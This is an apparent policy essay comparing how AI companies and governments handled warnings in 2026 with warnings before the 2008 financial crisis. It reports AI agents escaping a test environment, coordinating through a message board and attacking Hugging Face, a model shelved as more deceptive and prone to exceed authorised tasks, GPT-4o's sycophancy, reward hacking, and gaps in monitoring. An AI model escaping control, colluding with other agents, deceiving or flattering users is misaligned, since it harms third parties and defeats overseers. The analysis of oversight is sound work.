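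| 4–5 July | An internal service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The main break-in took place from 11 to 13 July, more than six weeks after the team's observation and two weeks after the June alert. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

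The evidence for the emails is weaker than the evidence for the later events. Reporters saw the emails, but the public doesn't know exactly when they were sent or who wrote them. The claim that OpenAI took no extra precautions afterwards comes only from the two anonymous employees. The dates in the table come from the company, which had little reason to invent warning signs it had missed.

The emails meet most of the definition of a credible warning. The writers worked at the company and named a specific weakness, though it is unclear what evidence they offered. The headline's word "ignored" is slightly misleading, since the executives did reply. But Kohn gave Rajan reasons to think that finance was safe, whereas these executives apparently answered a question about safety by talking about the release schedule, which had no bearing on whether monitoring was good enough.

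OpenAI has since confirmed part of what the employees were worried about. It acknowledged that its monitoring of some models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct had concentrated on models that staff used for coding rather than on research and testing. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company built the new system after learning what to look for. But the employees had asked for something that would help staff notice if the agents got out, which did not require predicting how they would do it.

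The company concluded, "with the benefit of hindsight", that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The hindsight qualification is fair for the observation in May, when nobody knew what the agents would do later, but less convincing for early July, when responders already knew that agents had taken over an internal service.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told The New York Times that the company took every security report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He also said that it needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development. His reply appears in 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the story. The two employees had already reached the executives, so the existence of internal channels does little to show that the company took their warnings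 seriously.

### Who knew, and who could stop the test

The divided-authority explanation fits the events of May to July best. The team in late May and the responders on 27 June both knew about the message board. Yet OpenAI wrote that in early July the message board's existence and importance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Those leaders treated the takeover of the internal service as a software problem and fixed the flaws they had found. On 8 July, the day after testing resumed, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

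Someone who knew about the messages might have asked why agents in separate tests were working together, a question that fixing the software would not have answered. UBS had a similar gap between its mortgage analysts and the people buying CDOs.

It is also unclear who had the authority to stop the test. OpenAI says the on-call staff "advised" that it could continue, which may mean somebody else decided. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the staff as making the decision themselves. OpenAI has since promised to define which model behavior staff must report to more senior people, which teams must respond and who may halt a test. These plans suggest that these responsibilities were not clear enough in June.

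The emails reached executives who could have ordered better monitoring. No law or rival agency prevented them from doing so, whereas the Treasury and Congress had blocked Born, so divided authority does not explain what happened to the emails.

### Whether OpenAI honestly misjudged the danger

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained the incident as an honest misjudgement. In *The Defender's Window*, he said it showed that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". He was in a position to know, since employees told The New York Times that he and Dane Stuckey, the head of information security, made many of the everyday security decisions. He also had an interest in this explanation, because people forgive a bad estimate more easily than a neglected warning.

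There is some evidence for his view. The agents got out in July through a previously unknown flaw, and OpenAI described the attack as the first known case of its kind. Staff therefore had no base rate for judging how often such activity would end in a breach. But Brockman also wrote that earlier in 2026 the company had begun to give only trusted defenders access to its models' hacking abilities. So OpenAI already thought those abilities were dangerous in the wrong hands. It seems to have underestimated the chance that models would use them against its own test environment without being asked.

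Whether the on-call staff made a reasonable decision on 27 June depends on numbers that outsiders don't have. Suppose stopping a test delays work by one day and a breach delays it by 30. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a breach is above about 3.3 percent. The staff were right to continue if one such alert in 40 leads to a breach (2.5 percent), but should have stopped if one in 20 does (5 percent).

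This calculation counts only OpenAI's losses. If Hugging Face and other victims together lose the same amount, the total loss is 60 days and the threshold falls to about 1.7 percent. Stopping would then be right even if only one alert in 40 were serious. A company that considers only its own losses will let too many tests continue, for the same reason that shareholders in a thinly capitalised bank may accept too much risk.

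In this case the staff had also investigated, which took little effort, and had traced the alert to a test in which agents were passing messages and moving through the company's network. That should have made them think this alert was more likely than the average one to point to a real problem, but nobody has published what they thought it meant.

OpenAI has changed the rule for the most serious alerts from its new monitoring system. It now expects the teams on call to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

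### Shared assumptions and release dates

In March 2025, Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, criticised a company post about its approach to safety, saying it treated concerns as alarmist unless people had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" (Fortune, 2025). If the on-call staff shared that attitude in June 2026, it would explain why they let a suspicious test continue. But Brundage had already left OpenAI when he commented and was judging a blog post, so his remark is weak evidence of what those staff believed.

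Staff who often see models cheat on tests may also have shared an assumption that the message board was just another example. OpenAI described "reward hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, as a common problem in training and testing. It also wrote that agents can misbehave in ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Either point could help explain the staff's decision, but neither is evidence of what they were thinking.

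The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Meta model also broke into a real company during a test, and that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three such cases of its own. Meta and Anthropic both blamed the same mistake by the same contractor, Irregular, so their cases are not independent evidence that the whole industry trusted its test environments too much.

Staff questioned the premise, which is the clearest evidence against groupthink. The two employees asked directly whether the monitoring was good enough, and others had raised concerns about testing for months, according to 凤凰网. In June 2005, by contrast, most members of the Federal Reserve's committee assumed that banks could absorb a fall in house prices. Some people at OpenAI seem to have doubted the equivalent assumption and told the people in charge.

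That makes the reply about release dates more important. It is direct evidence that the company was under pressure to move quickly, but weaker evidence of a career incentive, which would have to affect an individual's job, pay or reputation. The executives may have feared for their positions if a model came out late, but they may also have believed that falling behind competitors would be bad for the company or even for safety. The public record contains nothing about their bonuses or targets, and it is unknown whether the two employees suffered for speaking up.

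Named former staff have also described pressure from competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote in a post that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" (quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Charles Prince gave a similar explanation of why Citigroup could not stop making risky loans. The same objection applies to DePue's explanation, since OpenAI could have kept testing and added monitors.

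The emails and the later signals therefore seem to have failed for different reasons. The executives received the emails but put the schedule first. The signals of May and June probably failed because staff did not see how serious they were or did not pass on what they knew.

### What the outside investigation covered

OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the incident. The researchers gave the public a much better account of what the agents did, but were less able to explain the managers' actions.

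Three researchers had six days to review more than a million message-board entries. They relied for much of the analysis on an OpenAI model that was itself involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Jackson and Ford (2026) also reported in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the researchers had no access to the unreleased model behind 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI let them study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, though Forlini (2026) gave the start date as 7 July in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

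On either account, the investigation left out the emails and the observation in late May. If Forlini's date is right, it also left out the decision to let the June test continue. The limits may have been innocent, since there was a huge amount of material and little time. But the company whose decisions were in question also chose the investigators and decided what they could see. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. A published review that explained the June decision would help show whether the staff misjudged the danger or thought they could not stop the test.

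### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Nobody disputes these facts, but the two sides disagree about why the three were dismissed.

OpenAI maintained that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said it had acted "after a thorough investigation". The company told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo the company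 shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The three gave different accounts of what they had been told:

- Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.
- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without details and without putting anything in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.
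- Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting work and had not removed it when she asked.

Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. This conflicts with what Korbak says the company told him. In a four-page letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. METR declined to comment.

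OpenAI has not disclosed what information each of them mishandled, whom they shared it with or what the investigation found. An employer can have good reasons to keep such details private, but without them outsiders cannot choose between the two accounts. It would help to know whether other employees handled similar information the same way and kept their jobs. It would also help to know when the company began its inquiry, because one that started before the Hugging Face incident would be harder to explain as retaliation for the investigation.

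As with Richard Bowen at Citigroup, the timing is suspicious but does not prove a motive. The dismissals came after the breach, so they cannot explain why the earlier warnings failed, but they may affect later ones. The three wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Even if OpenAI had good grounds in all three cases, employees who do not know them may decide that talking to outside researchers is dangerous. The company could reduce that fear by telling staff exactly what they may share with an evaluator, which would not require publishing anyone's personnel file.

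### A cancelled release and a withdrawn update

OpenAI also made at least one costly decision in favour of caution. News broke on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

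This is nearly the opposite of what happened to the two employees' emails. Staff raised concerns, and OpenAI delayed the release. It was competing with Google and Anthropic at the time, so the delay probably put it at some disadvantage. OpenAI had also been changing its rules since the summer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August the company began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities.

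But the company made the decision under unusual pressure. The week before, it had disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that it had missed earlier cases of unauthorised access. It had paused the training of its most advanced models, according to 凤凰网. It may have learned to take internal concerns more seriously, or it may have been unwilling to risk another scandal. A later decision to hold back a model when few outsiders were watching would be better evidence that its habits had changed.

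The episode also shows that a warning is much easier to act on when it takes the form of a failed test. The model did not meet the standards the company had set for it. But the employees who worried about monitoring had apparently found a gap in the company's precautions, and there may have been no standard those precautions had to meet.

OpenAI had made the opposite choice in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company's standard tests looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Managers gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions.

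The managers' choice is easier to defend than the reply about release dates. The testers had an impression but could not point to a mechanism, so their unease was barely a credible warning by the standard used here, and the managers weighed it against evidence on the other side. They went wrong partly because OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and a flattering model could score well in the user trial because people often like a model that agrees with them. Good scores on tests that could not detect the problem were no more reassuring than the calm markets of 2005.

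OpenAI admitted within days that it had made the wrong call. It promised to treat such behavior as a possible reason to block a release, even when other measures looked good. This mistake was unusually easy to correct because millions of people could see the flattery and the company could restore the previous version. If a model escapes a test and breaks into other systems, it may do harm before anyone notices, and restoring an older model would not undo that harm.

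The GPT-4o case also gives some support to an earlier complaint, which three people made anonymously to reporters in 2024. They said members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush tests of the original GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. According to the Sun Journal, the company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. These cases suggest that launch plans often counted for more than testers' doubts, but they are also the cases that became news. Outsiders may never hear about a tester's concern that delays a model by two weeks while someone fixes the problem.

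### Older complaints and people who left

Concerns about security at OpenAI predate the Hugging Face incident. Five people told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that some employees had been raising them since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They worried mainly about theft of the company's technology, particularly by foreign governments. Anyone with access to its main code repository could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

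The sources are anonymous, and some of the details are in dispute. OpenAI told Reuters that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared code did not include the numerical values that determine how its models behave. But in October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' plans to visit Saudi Arabia. These allegations make the employees' concern about wide access to information look reasonable, though they don't prove that outsiders could easily steal the company's models.

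OpenAI eventually acted. One of the sources told Reuters that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. If that is accurate, the company could spare engineers for security once it decided the problem was urgent. The move does not show how many it could have spared in 2023, when the company was smaller.

Outside researchers also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that the lengths Hacktron had gone to were sad, according to messages seen by The New York Times and described by 凤凰网. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September another group's report of a flaw that exposed users' chats made little progress until one of its members contacted Stuckey and friends at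 the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. Neither group had jobs at OpenAI to lose, so fear of dismissal cannot explain why their reports met resistance.

Some insiders expressed their concern by leaving. NPR reported that the Hugging Face breach contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who then publicly warned about where the technology was heading and attracted lawmakers' attention. Giving up a job at a leading AI company is a sacrifice, so the person is probably sincere, but that does not make the forecast more accurate. A colleague with the same information might stay because he thinks the danger is exaggerated, or because he thinks he can reduce it better from inside. Newspapers rarely report decisions to stay, so a list of resignations overstates how much insiders agree that the danger is high.

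Resignations can also make a company less likely to hear the next warning because they remove doubters, as in Lo's account of corporate culture. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, called OpenAI's security measures very poor but said other AI companies were not much better. Worried staff who move to a competitor may therefore find the same problems.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR also examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

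The reason matters because capabilities are rising quickly. A bank can be safe because it has plenty of capital or because house prices have not fallen yet, but only the first kind of safety is likely to last. If METR is right, Anthropic could keep the same safeguards and procedures and still face a much higher risk with a later model.

METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and the company's methods never give a false alarm. If the methods would detect a real danger 90 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If they would detect it only 30 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 7 percent. Two companies could therefore publish equally reassuring results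 even though one had much weaker evidence that its model was safe.

Anthropic had also shown METR examples that it left out of the public version. These led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review differs from the warnings at OpenAI. METR agreed with the company's main conclusion but warned that the evidence did not support as much confidence as the conclusion seemed to offer. It neither reported nor predicted an accident. Few people gave that kind of warning about banks in 2005, when it might have been more useful than another forecast of house prices. Anthropic could respond without deciding whether its models are dangerous, for example by planting known examples of misconduct among its records and counting how many its monitors find.

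## How governments have handled warnings about AI

METR had reason to doubt Anthropic's monitoring because the company had shown it examples that the public never saw. An official who read only the public risk report would have had less reason. Governments often lack this kind of evidence about AI because the companies own the models and the records and employ many of the people who understand them.

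### How a warning reaches an official

A company's risk report is easy to obtain, but the company decides which tests to run and which results to publish. An official can check whether the report's conclusions follow from its evidence but can't tell whether the company's monitors missed something.

Official testing bodies can test AI models themselves. Two of the best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. The UK institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute ran the attacks itself, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI's claims about what the models could do. But it tested them with their safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's help.

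Such a test also reveals little about how a company uses its models. Before the Hugging Face breach, the warning signs were in OpenAI's alerts and logs and in what its staff had noticed. A government laboratory could have tested the same models for months without learning that an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in May.

How much outside researchers can see depends on the problem. Cryptographers can check a published attack on an encryption method without anyone's permission, but the researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident had access only to what OpenAI let them see.

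Open letters usually give officials little new evidence, and people can sign them without any access to a company. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Western intelligence agencies had already used almost the same words, "not years, it is months", in a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The two warnings support each other only if the agencies had evidence of their own.

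### Relying on companies for facts and for judgement

The IMF relied on American and British officials for facts about their banks, and it often adopted their conclusions too. Governments that use AI companies' data could come to accept the companies' judgement in the same way.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about this kind of influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Nine mentioned companies' control of information, and seven mentioned officials' deference to the companies' status, which is similar to the deference Kwak described among bank regulators. The interviews show that these experts worry about capture, but they do not measure how often capture has changed a decision.

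When leaders in an industry disagree about its risks, officials can choose which experts to believe. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for more government oversight of AI, and President Donald Trump refused. He listened instead to Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need and who had called the risks overblown. Trump phoned Huang during a podcast interview, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

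### What Trump said and what he required

Trump's public position changed several times in ten weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What Trump said or did | What it required of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 September | Said the warnings were about things that "won't happen", then called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | Nothing |
| 29 September | Signed an accord with the heads of leading technology companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, all voluntary |
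| 4 October | Announced a federal task force on AI | Nothing |
| Early November | Said he did not mind "guardrails" | Nothing |
| 19 November | Told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation | Nothing |

The September remarks followed an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. The warning was credible but far from conclusive, because breaking into one company is very different from taking over the internet.

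Unlike Kohn, who had answered Rajan with evidence, Trump did not discuss whether agents could do this. He blamed the warnings on a conspiracy that pleased only China and compared them to warnings about climate change, which he also called a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and asked why the leaders of an industry would call for rules that could bankrupt it.

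Trump's main argument was competition with China. In Ireland on 13 September he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", and suggested that winning would help deal with the risks (ChinaTechNews, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Two weeks later he ruled out "brakes" because the United States was "leading China by a lot" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

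This argument could be right. Suppose a six-month slowdown would cut the chance of a disastrous accident from 4 percent to 2 percent, but raise the chance of China taking the lead by 10 percentage points. The slowdown would be worthwhile only if the accident would be more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead, so someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be nearly as bad as the accident should oppose it.

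But a country that is a year ahead can slow down for six months and still be in front, so leading "by a lot" is a reason to think there is room for some caution. Trump could reply that nobody knows how long the lead will last, or that a rival might steal the technology, but he gave no estimate of either.

Amodei and his allies also wanted to reduce this cost through agreement with other countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said international coordination was where the industry would need the government's help. During Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But the same day, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had just held their first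 dialogue on AI.

The accord of 29 September was the most detailed of these steps. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. Outside audits could produce useful evidence if governments or the public see the results. But the auditors were to report to committees of the companies' own boards, and a company faces no legal penalty for breaking a moral promise. The accord therefore trusted companies to police themselves, much as Greenspan had trusted "private regulation".

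The task force could help with divided authority. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, so a warning that reaches it can get to the president through few intermediaries. Its stated purpose was to keep America in the lead and to protect the interests of Americans, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Those aims conflict whenever a warning calls for delay, and Trump did not say which should come first.

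By early November Trump thought that AI's risks could be managed and was open to guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 19 November he warned against rules that would "stifle" the industry, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). He did not define guardrails or robust regulation, so his view may not have changed between the two statements.

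The government was doing more in private than Trump's speeches suggested. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. ABC News reported that the government had also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. These actions limited companies far more than the accord did. But VandeHei does not name the models or give the reasons, so outsiders cannot judge whether officials were responding to sound warnings.

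### China and the United Nations

Some of the strongest official language about AI came from China. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

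An essay in a party journal can show officials which concerns are now acceptable to discuss, but it does not bind companies. China has had binding rules for public chatbots since 2023, though they deal mostly with content, personal data and registration. In the same month as the essay, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. A law requiring developers to prove they can control a model before releasing it would be much better evidence that the government had accepted the essay's warning.

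At a meeting of Pacific leaders that month, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A day later, Trump said that he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules (News Made Clear, *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety*, 2026). Xi's call is weak evidence of what China would accept, because a country that is behind has less to lose from a shared limit and may gain if the limit slows the country ahead.

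António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged governments in September to put guardrails on AI. On 23 November he asked them to agree within a year on a global framework for managing its risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The deadline makes his proposal easier to check than most, but he cannot enforce it. Countries would have to accept the framework, and the United States and China can each veto binding decisions of the UN Security Council. His term ends in December 2026, before the deadline.

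### The weaknesses in encryption

The same American government responded very differently to a warning about encryption. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying 61 by 53 is easier than finding the two factors of their product, 3,233. RSA, a common encryption method, uses numbers of around 600 digits, which ordinary computers can't factor in a useful time with any publicly known method. A large enough quantum computer could, so governments have been moving to "post-quantum" encryption, which is based on different mathematics.

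Anthropic had published some cryptographic results before the private warnings became known. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

The private findings were more serious. VandeHei reported that, from the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. In a summary of that report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic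 to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal (2026) noted that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed it.

On 2 December the NSA told organisations that run national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It said the encryption flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI say their models found, together with quantum computing, were a "significant threat". But the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

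Both statements can be true, because an adversary can collect encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose an agency's messages must stay secret for ten years, it needs four years to replace its encryption, and an adversary will be able to break the old system in twelve years. A message sent in year three would still use the old system and must stay secret until year thirteen, but the adversary could read it in year twelve. The agency therefore has to start soon, even though the break is twelve years away.

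Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that confirmed the discoveries but did not mention the reported pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. The request therefore went much further than a speech, but was apparently not a binding order.

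In September, Trump's reason not to slow down was competition with China. But in the cryptography case, intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the companies' work, which is a reason to do less of it until the companies can protect it. Competition with a rival can justify either speed or delay, depending on whether the work is more likely to help the country that does it or the country that steals it.

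### Whether specific warnings get faster responses

The encryption warning was easier to act on than Amodei's. It concerned a particular kind of mathematics, and the NSA employs people who can check it. Protecting government communications was already the agency's job. A remedy was also ready, and the NSA only had to ask people to adopt it sooner than they had already agreed to. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, noted that new purchases for national security systems already had to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order had moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030.

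Amodei's warning had none of these advantages. No official could test whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet a year later, and no single agency had the job of deciding whether AI companies should slow down. The remedy he wanted would also have been expensive. Share prices fell on the Monday after his essay at the prospect of less spending on data centres.

It is unclear how much of the encryption warning the NSA checked. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post about the July findings, explains that a complete attack is very easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A method that only makes an attack faster is harder to judge. Even when a computer can check the proof, an expert may have to confirm that it proves the right thing. The companies' claim that they could plausibly break encryption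 with more computing power is partly a forecast, so no one can verify it as easily as a complete attack.

People outside the government could check even less, because the companies did not publish their methods or name the affected systems. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, two common encryption methods, were affected. Otto linked the NSA's advice to papers in which Anthropic had weakened the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, but the companies later said that the new weaknesses were unrelated. The papers did leave Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the long-term security of the standards that the NSA wants everyone to adopt, although it had found no practical way to break them.

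Outsiders cannot tell exactly how fast the NSA responded, because the companies have not disclosed when they made their discoveries. Several months may have passed between the first private reports and the public advice. VandeHei wrote that the advice still came sooner than the companies had expected.

Even if the response was fast, one comparison is weak evidence about the cause. Suppose one theory is that officials respond quickly to half of specific warnings and a quarter of vague ones, and another is that they respond quickly to 37.5 percent of both. The chance of seeing a quick response to one specific warning and no quick response to one vague warning is 37.5 percent under the first theory and about 23 percent under the second. Someone who had considered the theories equally likely should then be only about 62 percent confident in the first. That calculation also ignores other differences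 between the warnings, including whether they were public, whether they went to an agency or a president, and whether they had a cheap remedy.

The financial crisis also provides counterexamples. Gramlich's proposal was specific, easy to check and within the Fed's existing responsibilities, but Greenspan still opposed it. Born's questions were within her agency's responsibilities too, but other agencies persuaded Congress to stop her. No rival agency publicly opposed the NSA's advice, which may have mattered as much as the quality of the evidence.

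The known cases are also a poor sample. The encryption warning stayed secret for months and became public partly because the NSA wanted organisations to act on it. If officials received an equally specific warning that year and did nothing, they and the company that gave it might have had no reason to tell anyone.

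## How far the comparison between finance and AI holds

The encryption warning was about mathematics that experts could check, much as supervisors could have counted mortgage bonds in 2005. Warnings that AI may escape human control are harder to check, and people disagree about how relevant a banking crisis is to them.

### Three views of the AI race

Some people see the pressures of 2008 in AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter stating that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) called the race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

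On this view, the reassurance about AI is also familiar from finance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that with the right choices people can make AI's risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Kohn's case in 2005 relied on "private regulation" in a similar way. Much depends on the belief that careful developers can keep the risk small, and nobody can test that belief yet on the much stronger models that the companies expect to build.

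Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, which will delay its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They say many AI executives ignore such delays, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, whose main plan is to slow the technology down. Kapoor and colleagues would rather reform institutions and make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

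David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, suspects that some warnings serve the people who give them. In September he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). When Amodei outlined a law on advanced AI at the end of November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He argued that large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. Suppose the rules cost $20 million a year to follow. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but twice the revenue of a startup that takes in $10 million. Such a law would protect large companies from competition even if the people who wrote it cared only about safety.

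### A catastrophe with no base rate

Greenwood and colleagues could estimate how often banking crises begin because they had 50 to count. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because there has never been one, so an estimate depends heavily on what someone compares AI with. The lack of past cases does not make the danger small or large.

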